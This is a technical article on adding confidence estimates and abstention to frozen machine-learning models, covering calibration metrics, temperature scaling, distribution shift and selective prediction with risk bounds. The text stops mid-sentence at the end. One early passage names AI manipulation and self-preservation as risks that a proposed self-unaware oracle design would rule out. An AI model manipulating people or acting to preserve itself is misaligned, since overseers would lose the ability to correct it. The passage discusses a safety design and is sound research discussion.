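# Confidence and abstention added to a frozen predictor: calibration, conformal prediction, selective prediction and deferral

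## Fixed predictors and where confidence in their answers can come from

Most machine-learning models answer every input, including those they get wrong. Some methods leave the model unchanged and add a separate step that estimates how far to trust each answer and decides what to do with it. The main ones are calibration, selective prediction, conformal prediction and learning to defer. The option to abstain predates modern neural networks, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces it to a 1957 paper by Chow.

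A *frozen predictor* is a trained model whose weights no longer change. A *wrapper* is any procedure that engineers add after training to turn the predictor's outputs into a confidence, a set of answers or a decision. Suppose a public library uses a language model to answer questions that readers type into its enquiry page. One part of the wrapper, the *gate*, releases each answer, withholds it, or sends the question to a librarian. The gate uses a *score*, a number that ranks answers from most to least trusted. Nobody trained the model to represent its own errors, so the library can learn about them only through the wrapper.

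### Why leave the predictor alone

People who use a model often can't change it. Many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns text, and sometimes probabilities, but never the weights. An organisation that has the weights may still prefer not to change them, because retraining takes computing time and can alter behaviour that has already passed its tests. A wrapper that adds confidence estimates or abstention to the model is small by comparison. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) used a small network, with at most six uncertainty scores per question as input, to predict the errors of language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

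Some proposals for safer AI would deliberately give the core no knowledge of itself. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Steven Byrnes proposed a system that learns to predict data about the world but has no concept of "me" in its world-model. It might learn from news stories that an AI project runs on a certain supercomputer in Mexico without concluding that it is that project. Byrnes argued that manipulation and self-preservation would be impossible for a system that doesn't know it is a computation running in the world. Ordinary, unintelligent interface code would pass it questions. The main objection in the replies was that nobody knows how to build such an oracle, since a system often makes better predictions if it models itself as something that affects the world. The commenter who raised this agreed that the oracle would probably be safe. Byrnes conceded that one of his three examples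 was less clear than he had thought.

A group around the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes a weaker claim about the core of its Scientist AI design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a machine with "no built-in situational awareness" and no persistent goals, which turns each query into a probability and keeps no state between queries. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) surrounds this core with a deployment layer that can answer, withhold the answer, or check it against a guardrail first. If the predicted harm of answering exceeds that of abstaining by more than a set threshold, the system returns a "no prediction" symbol. This gate acts on expected harm, whereas the library's gate acts on expected error. The core is not self-ignorant in Byrnes's sense either, because it may forecast the effects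 of its own released outputs, but training never rewards it for those effects.

### Uncertainty about the answer and the chance of being right

Write $x$ for a question and $y$ for a possible answer. The predictor assigns a probability $p(y \mid x)$ to each answer, and a decision rule $h$ picks one, usually the most probable. The gate needs something else, namely the probability that this predictor is right on this question. Rabanser and Papernot write it as

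$$\eta_h(x) = \Pr(h(x) = Y \mid X = x),$$

where $Y$ is the true answer. The subscript matters. Take a yes/no question on which the evidence leaves a 60% chance that "yes" is correct. One predictor puts 0.9 on "yes" and another puts 0.9 on "no". They are equally certain, yet the first has a 0.6 chance of being right and the second 0.4. The top value of $p(y \mid x)$ is sure to equal $\eta_h(x)$ only if the predictor's distribution matches the world's.

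Ordinary training gives little reason to expect a match. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, point out that standard maximum-likelihood training settles on a single function from inputs to distributions, with no mechanism or incentive for representing doubt about whether that function is correct. They also observe that researchers read the same distribution in two ways, as confidence in the prediction or as a forecast of how human annotators would divide over the label. If a model spreads its probability evenly, all the answers may be acceptable, or the model may lack the information to choose among them. Doubt that lies in the data, and that further training can't remove, is called *aleatoric* uncertainty. Doubt that comes from what the model lacks is called *epistemic* uncertainty.

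A gate that confuses ambiguity in the question with uncertainty in the model makes avoidable mistakes. The question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has at least two acceptable answers, 256 in total and 21 before the difficulty stops rising. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained an error predictor on how much a model's sampled answers varied, and it gave this question a 73.8% chance of error. When they added an estimate of the question's ambiguity, the predicted chance fell to 0.0%, and a question about the number of lines in a sonnet got 1.2%. The example makes the method look somewhat better than it is, since the estimated ambiguity of the two questions was close, at 0.53 and 0.44. However, on the two larger of their three datasets, all five models did worse on ambiguous questions than on clear ones, even though the scoring accepted any valid answer.

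A model's measured uncertainty can also be low when its answer is wrong. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) tested three language models with misleading background text. The models gave wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly without the text, and their measured uncertainty stayed low.

From here on, *confidence* means an estimate of $\eta_h(x)$ for a single answer, while uncertainty describes the whole distribution over answers. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of the capital of France, where uncertainty depends on the probabilities of Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and all other answers, and confidence depends only on the probability of Paris.

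### Calibration and discrimination

Nobody can observe $\eta_h(x)$ for a single question. The library learns only whether the answer was right, so it has to grade its confidences over many answers, using two properties. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the observed frequency of right answers. When confidences are calibrated, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical level.

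The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins $B_m$ of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

For discrimination the usual measure is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

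$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - z_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for ECE and Brier.

Now take a model that is right on 70% of questions and give it two different wrappers. The first attaches 0.7 to every answer. The second attaches 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one. With ten bins of equal width the results are:

| Confidence attached | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
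| 0.7 to everything | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.98 if wrong | 0.287 | 0.288 | 1 |

The first wrapper is perfectly calibrated but useless to a gate, which could use it only to release every answer or none. With the second, the library can set its threshold at 0.985 and never release a wrong answer, but anyone who reads "98%" beside a wrong answer will be badly misled. The first wrapper has the better (lower) Brier score. The score is a calibration term, minus a term for how well the confidences separate the cases, plus a term that depends only on the model's accuracy. That gives 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21 for the first wrapper and 0.288 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.288 for the second.

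The second wrapper's fault is easier to repair than the first's. Relabelling 0.99 as 1 and 0.98 as 0 makes the second wrapper perfect, but the first gives every answer the same number, so no relabelling can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot find a similar pattern in real classifiers, where adjustments that only stretch or compress the confidence scale seldom improve a gate's choices because they rarely change the ranking of the answers.

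All of these measures have flaws. Baan and colleagues note, among other known faults, that ECE depends on the binning and that a model can minimise it by reporting overall frequencies, as the first wrapper does. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of how language models assess themselves, that AUROC mixes the quality of the confidence with how good the model is at the task. The survey cites a comparison by Cacioli in which AUROC ranked the models in exactly the reverse order to the M-ratio, a measure from psychology that corrects for task ability.

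### Four sources of information

The predictor's output probabilities are the source of confidence that needs the least extra computation, because the predictor already computes them to choose its answer. The wrapper reuses them as a measure of reliability. A language model writes its answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the product of the token probabilities is the probability of the whole string. That is the probability of one wording, so the probability of a single answer is split among phrasings such as "Poland" and "She was born in Poland". *U-Space* (2026) accordingly warns against equating sequence probability with reliability. Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem, and the probability of the chosen option can be a strong signal of whether it is correct. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) reports that on 12,032 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark,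 the model DeepSeek-v3.2 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.554 when it was right and 0.249 when it was wrong. These averages don't show how much the two groups overlap.

A wrapper can also ask the model how confident it is. The reply comes through the same output channel, but it is a statement about the model's own correctness. *U-Space* describes such statements as often overconfident. They are also coarse. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Dai in which models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and more than 75% of their replies fell on three values.

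If the interface returns only text, the library can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Staliūnaitė and colleagues drew ten samples per question. One of their measures, *semantic entropy*, groups the samples by meaning and computes $-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$, where $q_k$ is the share of probability in group $k$. If those shares are estimated by counting samples, ten samples that all name Poland as Marie Curie's birthplace give 0, and seven for Poland with three for France give 0.61. Semantic entropy measures consistency, so a model that repeats one wrong answer ten times gets the best possible score.

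The third source is the hidden activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer. Reading them requires access to the weights. A *hidden-state probe* is a small classifier that predicts from these activations whether the answer is right. It is a wrapper, because engineers train it on labelled examples while the predictor stays frozen. But it may pick up information about the network's reliability that the network computed and that never reached the output. A successful probe shows only that activations differ between right and wrong answers, and the difference could reflect the question's topic or difficulty.

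Activations can hold information that the outputs lack. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to try to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. On AmbigQA, where people had labelled the ambiguity, activations from a middle layer reached an AUROC of 0.73, while none of their six uncertainty measures exceeded 0.55. The advantage disappeared on TriviaQA, where a language model had supplied the labels.

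Finally, a wrapper can ignore the predictor's computation and have another model read the input. In one set-up from *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), a second model receives the question and the first model's name, then predicts "yes" or "no" whether the first will answer correctly. It is trained on records of the first model's successes and failures. Such an *outside predictor* uses nothing that the first model computes about the question or its own reliability, so it would work just as well around a core like Byrnes's. It can also give its score before the first model runs, so the library could send a question the first model would probably get wrong straight to a librarian.

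### When the questions change

The library fits most wrappers on a *calibration set*, which consists of labelled examples that the predictor did not see in training. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to fit a model or wrapper and the data it is later applied to. There are three standard kinds.

Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes while the right answer to each input stays the same. Suppose the wrapper gives history and chemistry questions the same confidence of 0.8, and the model is right on 90% of the history questions and 70% of the chemistry ones. With equal numbers of each, overall accuracy is 80% and the wrapper is calibrated. If chemistry questions then become nine in ten, overall accuracy falls to 72%, even though no individual answer has become less reliable.

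*Label shift* changes how common each answer is, but the distribution of inputs for a given answer stays the same. Suppose readers paste in claims and ask whether they are true. In an ordinary week one claim in five is false, but during a wave of rumours three in five are. For a claim whose wording offers no clue, the probability that "true" is correct falls from 80% to 40%.

The third kind, often called *concept shift*, is a change in the relation between input and answer. When an election brings in a new prime minister, the correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes but the question's wording doesn't. The frozen predictor still computes the same probabilities and activations and draws its samples from the same distribution. An outside predictor fitted before the election also receives the same input. All four sources support the same confidence as when the old answer was correct,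 so the library can learn of the change only from other information, such as a librarian marking the answer wrong.

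## Temperature scaling and other ways to rescale confidence

The simplest wrapper keeps every answer and corrects only its confidence. For neural networks, the usual method is *temperature scaling*, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single number. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the formula to a test of probability forecasts that Cox published in 1958. Temperature scaling became popular after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that accurate modern networks were badly overconfident.

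On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network of an older design had an ECE of 4.85%, while a more accurate 110-layer ResNet had one of 16.53%. Part of the reason is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence, and it stays just as confident on new images that it gets wrong. Late in one ResNet's training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities for the same test images got worse. Guo and colleagues linked the problem to larger networks and weaker regularisation but did not claim to have shown a cause.

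### Dividing by one number

A classifier with $K$ labels computes a number $z_k$ for each label, its *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides each logit by a *temperature* $T > 0$ before that step:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

For the logits (4, 1, 0), the top label has probability 0.936 at $T=1$, which leaves the model unchanged. At $T=2$ the logits become (2, 0.5, 0) and the top probability falls to 0.736. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, and those below 1 sharpen it. Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, so the chosen label and the model's accuracy stay the same.

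Temperature scaling also works with a library that returns probabilities but no logits. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the sum of these powers gives the same result as dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax. For (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) and $T=2$, this means taking square roots and dividing by their sum, and the top probability is again 0.736.

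To choose $T$, engineers run the frozen model on a calibration set of $n$ examples and minimise the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of minus the log of the probability given to the true label $y_i$:

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_{y_i}(x_i; T).$$

Suppose the library's model labels pasted claims as true or false, and the larger logit is always 4 above the other, so its raw confidence is always 98.2%. If it is right on 80% of the calibration claims, the loss is lowest when the rescaled confidence is also 80%, which happens at $T = 4/\ln 4 \approx 2.89$.

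Real logits vary from input to input, and one number can't correct every level of confidence separately. Mattei and Loureiro show that the fitted $T$ corrects one average, making the loss measured on the calibration set equal to the loss expected under the rescaled probabilities. $T$ is easy to find because the loss is convex in $1/T$ and has a single minimum as long as the model makes at least one mistake on the calibration set. If it makes none, which could easily happen with 30 calibration questions, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches 0, and the wrapper gives every answer 100% confidence. As one safeguard, Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1.

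### The order of inputs can change

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as preserving the ranking of predictions. That is true of the labels for one input. It isn't always true across inputs, which is the ranking that a gate uses, once there are three or more labels:

| Logits | Top probability at $T=1$ | Top probability at $T=2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.787 | 0.576 |
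| (1, 0, −10) | 0.731 | 0.621 |

With three or more labels, changing the temperature $T$ can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. The odds against the top label are the sum of $e^{-d/T}$ over the other labels, where $d$ is how far each label's logit lies below the top one. An input with logits (2, 0, 0) has two other labels at distance 2, while an input with logits (1, 0, −10) has one at distance 1 and another too far away to matter. Raising $T$ reduces the effect of distance, so the number of nearby labels matters more. The first input has the higher confidence until $T$ reaches about 1.44, when the second overtakes it, and a gate that can release only one of the two answers would switch to the second. With two labels, each input has only one distance, so a single temperature can't change the order. Rabanser and Papernot found that such swaps are rare in real classifiers.

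### Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression

*Platt scaling* is the older method for two labels. It fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, by minimising the same loss, and returns

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}.$$

With $b=0$ this is temperature scaling with $T=1/a$. The offset $b$ corrects a bias towards one label regardless of the input, so it can change the chosen label. Fitting $a$ and $b$ takes little data. *Matrix scaling*, the extension to many labels, needs more because it replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz+b$, which has $K^2+K$ numbers to fit, or 10,100 for 100 labels.

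*Histogram binning* sorts the calibration answers into bins by raw confidence and replaces each confidence with the share of right answers in its bin, without fitting a formula. If the bin from 0.9 to 1 holds 100 answers and 80 are right, a new answer with raw confidence 0.97 gets 0.8. That share has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which would rise to 8 with 25 answers and the same share right. *Isotonic regression* also produces a step function, but it chooses the bin edges and corrected confidences together. It minimises squared error while ensuring that a higher raw confidence never gets a lower corrected one. The extra freedom makes it easier to fit noise in a small calibration set.

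Guo and colleagues compared these methods on images and text. For binning and isotonic regression they treated each label as a separate yes/no question, so the number of examples per label mattered. A selection of their results, with ECE in percent:

| Data and network | Labels | Calibration examples | No correction | Temperature | Histogram binning | Isotonic | Matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
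| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 100 | 5,000 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 25.49 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.36 | 4.77 | did not converge |
| Film reviews, TreeLSTM | 5 | 1,101 | 6.71 | 2.56 | 2.09 | 1.65 | 2.39 |

Matrix scaling did more harm than good on CIFAR-100, which had about 50 calibration images per label. Isotonic regression beat temperature scaling on the film reviews, which had about 220 calibration examples per label. Histogram binning had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in three of Guo and colleagues' 15 image results, so their conclusion that temperature scaling outperformed every other method on images is slightly overstated. They also tried *vector scaling*, which allows a separate multiplier for each label. The fitted multipliers were nearly equal, so a single multiplier could correct most of the networks' miscalibration.

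Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes the chosen label. A more flexible method that keeps the same labels must therefore be nonlinear. One option is a separate temperature $T(x)$ for each input, which a small network computes from the input or from the frozen model's activations. This can change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence, even when there are only two labels, and the calibration set has to be large enough to fit a function. Another option is to pool all the labels and fit one increasing curve, which needs far fewer examples than fitting one curve per label.

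### Newer image models and instruction-tuned language models

Accurate networks can be underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six image classifiers on ImageNet: three established designs (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) and three newer ones from 2022 and 2023 (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). The newer models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the Vision Transformer (86.2% compared with 81.8%) but worse calibrated (an ECE of 9.4% compared with 3.8%).

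Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the Vision Transformer's to 2.1%, but did little for the Swin Transformer. A pooled form of isotonic regression and a method that fits smooth curves (splines) did better on all six. An underconfident model needs a temperature below 1, so the safeguard that forbids such temperatures would have blocked the correction.

Language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and chain-of-thought reasoning both damage that calibration, according to Mattei and Loureiro, who cite Nakkiran and colleagues. Scaling with a single temperature often fails to restore it. In *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026) tested instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) on five text-classification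 tasks with between 2 and 77 labels. They scored each label by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in its name, for example "Educational Institution", and then rescaled the scores to sum to 1.

LLaMA chose labels better than chance, but on four of the five tasks its probabilities had a worse log loss than those of a system that ignores the text and always reports how common each label is. Estienne and colleagues found that temperature scaling was often ineffective on these tasks. Adding one offset per label, as Platt scaling does for two labels, worked significantly better and sometimes came close to fine-tuning the model. The offsets help because a language model may assign higher probability to some label names regardless of the text, and a temperature can weaken that bias but not reverse it. The drawback is that offsets can change which label is chosen.

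The fitted temperature is also different from a chatbot's "temperature" setting, which users adjust to make its text more or less varied. That setting rescales each token separately, and Mattei and Loureiro use a two-token example to show that raising it can make the text as a whole less varied. Their first token is 1 with probability 0.51. The second is 1 with probability 0.51 if the first was 1, and with probability 0.01 if the first was 0. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the entropy of the pair from 1.077 to 1.067. The effect is small, but it means that a wrapper based on repeated samples has to keep the temperature its engineers used when fitting it. Changing the temperature can also invalidate a conformal guarantee.

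### Why one temperature fails on harder data

Guo and colleagues assumed that the calibration and test data come from the same distribution. In the library's true/false example, $T=2.89$ gave the correct confidence of 80%. If the claims got harder, so that the model was right on only 60% of them but its winning logit was still 4 above the other, the wrapper would still report 80%. The right temperature would then be $4/\ln 1.5 \approx 9.87$, although the old temperature's 80% would be closer to 60% than the raw 98.2%.

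Rescaling an underconfident model can leave it worse calibrated than doing nothing if its accuracy later falls. Suppose a model gives every claim 70% confidence and is right on 85% of them. A fitted temperature of about 0.49 raises its confidence to 85%. If harder claims then cut accuracy to 72% while the logits stay the same, the raw confidence is 2 points too low and the rescaled confidence is 13 points too high.

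Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, measure the difficulty of a data set by its ratio of wrong to right answers. Wrong answers contribute much more to the loss than right ones, so the ratio strongly affects the fitted $T$. They resampled an ImageNet calibration set to different ratios and tested each fitted temperature on ordinary ImageNet images. The best results came from sets near the original ratio of 0.27. Whether an old temperature still works also depends on the logit gap. If the gap on the library's harder claims had shrunk from 4 to about 1.17, the old temperature would have given the correct 60%.

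*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), an early large benchmark of this problem, compared how well existing uncertainty methods maintained accuracy and calibration on classification tasks under shift. Zou and colleagues cite it as evidence that temperature scaling can fail under shift. Studies in those years usually found that calibration gets worse as the shift gets larger.

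Hekler and colleagues found that this no longer holds for every model. They used 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet, made by applying 19 kinds of damage, such as fog, blur and compression, at five levels of severity. They also used two sets of real photographs. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new images collected in the same way as the originals. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them, so it is an unfair test of the ResNet-50 in the study.

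Without any rescaling, the three older models became more miscalibrated as the corruption got worse, while the three newer ones became better calibrated. On ImageNet-V2, the older models' ECE was 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points higher than on ordinary ImageNet, and the newer models' was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower. On ImageNet-A, the newer models' calibration stayed roughly stable. The two groups differ because shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, which increases calibration error in an overconfident model but offsets some of it in an underconfident one.

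Rescaling removes the underconfidence that would have offset the shift. All the wrappers in the study were fitted on ordinary ImageNet images, and they worked well up to severity 2. At severities 4 and 5, all four methods worsened EVA's calibration, with temperature scaling raising its ECE by 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5. Rescaling worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2, a moderate shift. It still improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A.

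Rescaling still helped the ResNet and the Vision Transformer on both sets of real photographs. Even under severe shift, the rescaled newer models had a lower ECE than the rescaled older ones. The flexible methods lost most of their advantage over temperature scaling as the shift grew. On the Vision Transformer at severity 5, temperature scaling was better than both isotonic regression and splines.

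The newer models' resistance to shift seems to come more from their training than from their design. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, Vision Transformer, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four kinds of medical image: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. When they corrupted the skin photographs, calibration error rose along with classification error in all four models, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Hekler and colleagues attribute the newer models' resistance on ImageNet to pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, but they ran no experiment that separates training from architecture. Isotonic regression and splines performed best on ImageNet but not on the medical images, where temperature scaling was among the most reliable methods.

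### Repairs and what they need to know

Zou and colleagues propose to fit two calibrators and blend them. They fit one on the ordinary calibration set and the other on a hard set, which they make by resampling the same images until there are ten wrong answers for every right one. For temperature scaling the blend is

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{\alpha}{T_{\text{easy}}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{T_{\text{hard}}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average confidence on the new data}}{\text{average confidence on the calibration set}}.$$

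The method needs a batch of new inputs but no labels for them. On sketches of ImageNet objects, a ResNet-152 had an ECE of 24.6% without rescaling, 15.8% with ordinary temperature scaling and 10.4% with this method. On a set of adversarially selected photographs, the ECE fell only from 42.6% to 38.1%, so the confidences were still close to useless. The method made no real difference on the easiest of the six shifted sets.

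The weak point is $\alpha$, because it uses the model's own confidence to detect when that confidence is miscalibrated. In the library example, the claims got harder but the logits didn't change, so average confidence stayed the same, $\alpha$ was 1, and the blend returned the old temperature. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that average confidence may be a poor guide to some shifts, such as adversarial attacks.

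*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses data from several known sources, or domains, such as 20 hospitals. One temperature can look good on the pooled data but be wrong for a single hospital. The method therefore fits a separate temperature for each domain, then fits a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the activations in the network's last hidden layer. The regression gives each new input its own temperature, so the method works even on a single input whose domain is unknown.

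Yu and colleagues tested predicted temperatures on microscope images of cells, with four domains for fitting and 14 unseen ones for testing. On the unseen domains, a ResNet-50 had an average ECE of 26.2% without rescaling, 13.8% with a single temperature and 5.3% with predicted temperatures. For one network on corrupted ImageNet images, a single temperature didn't help (6.5%, against 6.3% without rescaling), while predicted temperatures gave 4.3%. Predicted temperatures did slightly worse than a single temperature on a minority of domains.

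This repair needs more than the blend does. The library would need labelled examples from several domains, a record of each example's domain, and access to the model's activations. The new domain also has to resemble the old ones. Yu and colleagues prove that the calibration error in a new domain is at most the sum of the error on the known domains, the distance between the new inputs and the closest mixture of the old ones, a term for limited data, and a term that is small only if one calibration rule suits both old and new domains. The library can use unlabelled inputs to estimate the distance, but it needs labels from the new domain to check whether one rule suits both. Neither repair uses such labels, so neither can detect a concept shift such as the change of prime minister.

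## Selective prediction: answering only above a threshold

Temperature scaling improves the confidence given to each answer but still releases every answer. *Selective prediction* releases the predictor's answer $h(x)$ only if the score $g(x)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise abstains. The library has to choose both the score and the threshold. If the score ranks wrong answers above right ones, no threshold can release the right ones and withhold the wrong ones.

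### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs $d$. Answering question $x$ then has an expected cost of $1-\eta_h(x)$, where $\eta_h(x)$ is the chance that the predictor is right. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when

$$1-\eta_h(x) \le d, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \eta_h(x) \ge 1-d.$$

Under *Chow's rule*, if a wrong answer wastes ten minutes of a reader's time and asking a librarian takes two, then $d = 2/10 = 0.2$, and the library should answer only when the chance of being right is at least $1 - d = 0.8$.

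Suppose a third of the questions have a 0.95 chance of a right answer, a third 0.85 and a third 0.6. The rule answers the first two groups and abstains on the last, for an average loss of 0.133 per question. Answering every question would give an average loss of 0.2, as would abstaining on every question. The *selective risk*, the error rate among released answers, is 10%, although the rule allows up to a 20% chance of error on any single answer.

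The rule uses the true $\eta_h(x)$, which is unknown in practice. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, note that the top probability is the best possible score for counting errors if the network's probabilities match the real ones. If they don't match, a threshold of 0.8 can correspond to almost any accuracy. The library's model from the previous section had a raw confidence of 98.2% on every claim, so it would pass the threshold even on the harder claims, where it was right only 60% of the time. Chow's rule therefore needs calibrated confidence as well as a good ranking.

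### The risk-coverage curve

Often nobody can put a price on an error. The library can instead look at every possible threshold and pick an acceptable trade-off. For $N$ test questions, with $e_i=1$ if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 otherwise, the answer rate $c$ and the selective risk $r$ at threshold $\tau$ are

$$c(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[g(x_i)\ge\tau], \qquad r(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[g(x_i)\ge\tau]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[g(x_i)\ge\tau]}.$$

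Plotting $r$ against $c$ gives the *risk-coverage curve* ("coverage" is the literature's word for the answer rate). Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, measured such a curve for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The score was the entropy of the network's output probabilities, with low entropy counting as high confidence:

| Answer rate | Wrong answers among those released | Selective risk |
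| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 708 of 10,000 | 7.08% |
| 90% | 281 of 9,000 | 3.12% |
| 80% | 98 of 8,000 | 1.23% |
| 70% | 43 of 7,000 | 0.61% |
| 50% | 8 of 5,000 | 0.16% |

Withholding the least trusted tenth of the answers removed 427 of the 708 errors.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which averages the selective risk over all answer rates. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects that selective risk describes one operating point and isn't suited to averaging over thresholds. For example, with 100 questions, a mistake on the most trusted answer counts at every answer rate and adds 5.2 percentage points to the average, while a mistake on the fiftieth adds only 0.7. The paper proposes multiplying selective risk by the answer rate, which gives the chance that an incoming question gets a wrong answer. The two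 mistakes then add 1.0 and 0.5 points. Also, when two curves cross, comparing their areas doesn't show which score is better at the answer rate the library wants.

### Choosing a threshold that bounds the risk

The library might want at most 5% of its released answers to be wrong. The lowest threshold that meets this limit on the calibration set may do so only by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) showed how to account for this with trained neural networks. They ranked inputs by top probability and put a binomial confidence bound on the error rate.

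Suppose a threshold releases $m$ calibration answers, of which $k$ are wrong. The upper bound $U$ is the error rate at which $k$ or fewer mistakes would have probability only $\delta$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}U^{j}(1-U)^{m-j}=\delta.$$

If the true selective risk were above $U$, a result this good would occur with probability less than $\delta$. The wrapper picks the threshold that lets it answer most often while keeping $U$ within the limit. If all $m$ released answers are correct, the formula reduces to $U=1-\delta^{1/m}$, which gives a bound of 3.0% for $m=100$ and $\delta=0.05$.

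Trying many thresholds on the same calibration set makes it more likely that at least one bound fails by chance, so $\delta$ has to be divided among the attempts. Gogulapati examined 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration-set size and gave each one $\delta=0.05/315$, so that all 315 bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%. This correction is cautious. With entropy as the score and 1,000 calibration images, the chosen threshold released 846 answers with 15 errors, an error rate of 1.8%, but the bound was 4.03%. On the test images the selective risk was 2.05%, far below the 5% limit. A less cautious correction could probably have released more answers.

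Geifman and El-Yaniv reported a guarantee, with probability 99.9%, of an error rate of at most 2% on ImageNet while answering almost 60% of the images. An answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's five most probable. The 99.9% means that at most one in a thousand randomly drawn calibration sets would lead to a threshold with a true error rate above 2%. It is not the chance that an answer is right. The bound applies to the average over all released answers, so a question-answering model with the same guarantee could have a far higher error rate on chemistry questions.

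All of this assumes that the calibration examples and the future inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. The engineers must also fix the model, the score and the candidate thresholds before they look at the calibration labels.

### Scores from a classifier's outputs and activations

Top probability is the usual baseline, and another common choice is the *margin*, the difference between the two highest probabilities. Top probability, margin and entropy all give the same ranking when there are two labels, but their rankings can differ when there are more. For example, with twelve labels, one image might have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 for its two leading labels, while another has 0.45 for its leading label and 0.05 for each of the rest. The first image ranks higher by top probability, but the second ranks higher by margin, 0.40 to 0.05. If the probabilities are accurate,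 top probability gives the right ranking, so the margin can help only when they aren't.

Other scores use the logits directly, such as the largest logit or the difference between the two largest. Cattelan and Silva tested many such scores on 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, because some very accurate networks are surprisingly bad at ranking their own mistakes. With top probability as the score, the error rate of an EfficientNet-V2-XL did not fall below 5% at any answer rate, and at low answer rates it rose as the model answered less.

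One of the best repairs was to subtract the mean logit $\mu$, divide by the overall size of what remains, and use the largest result:

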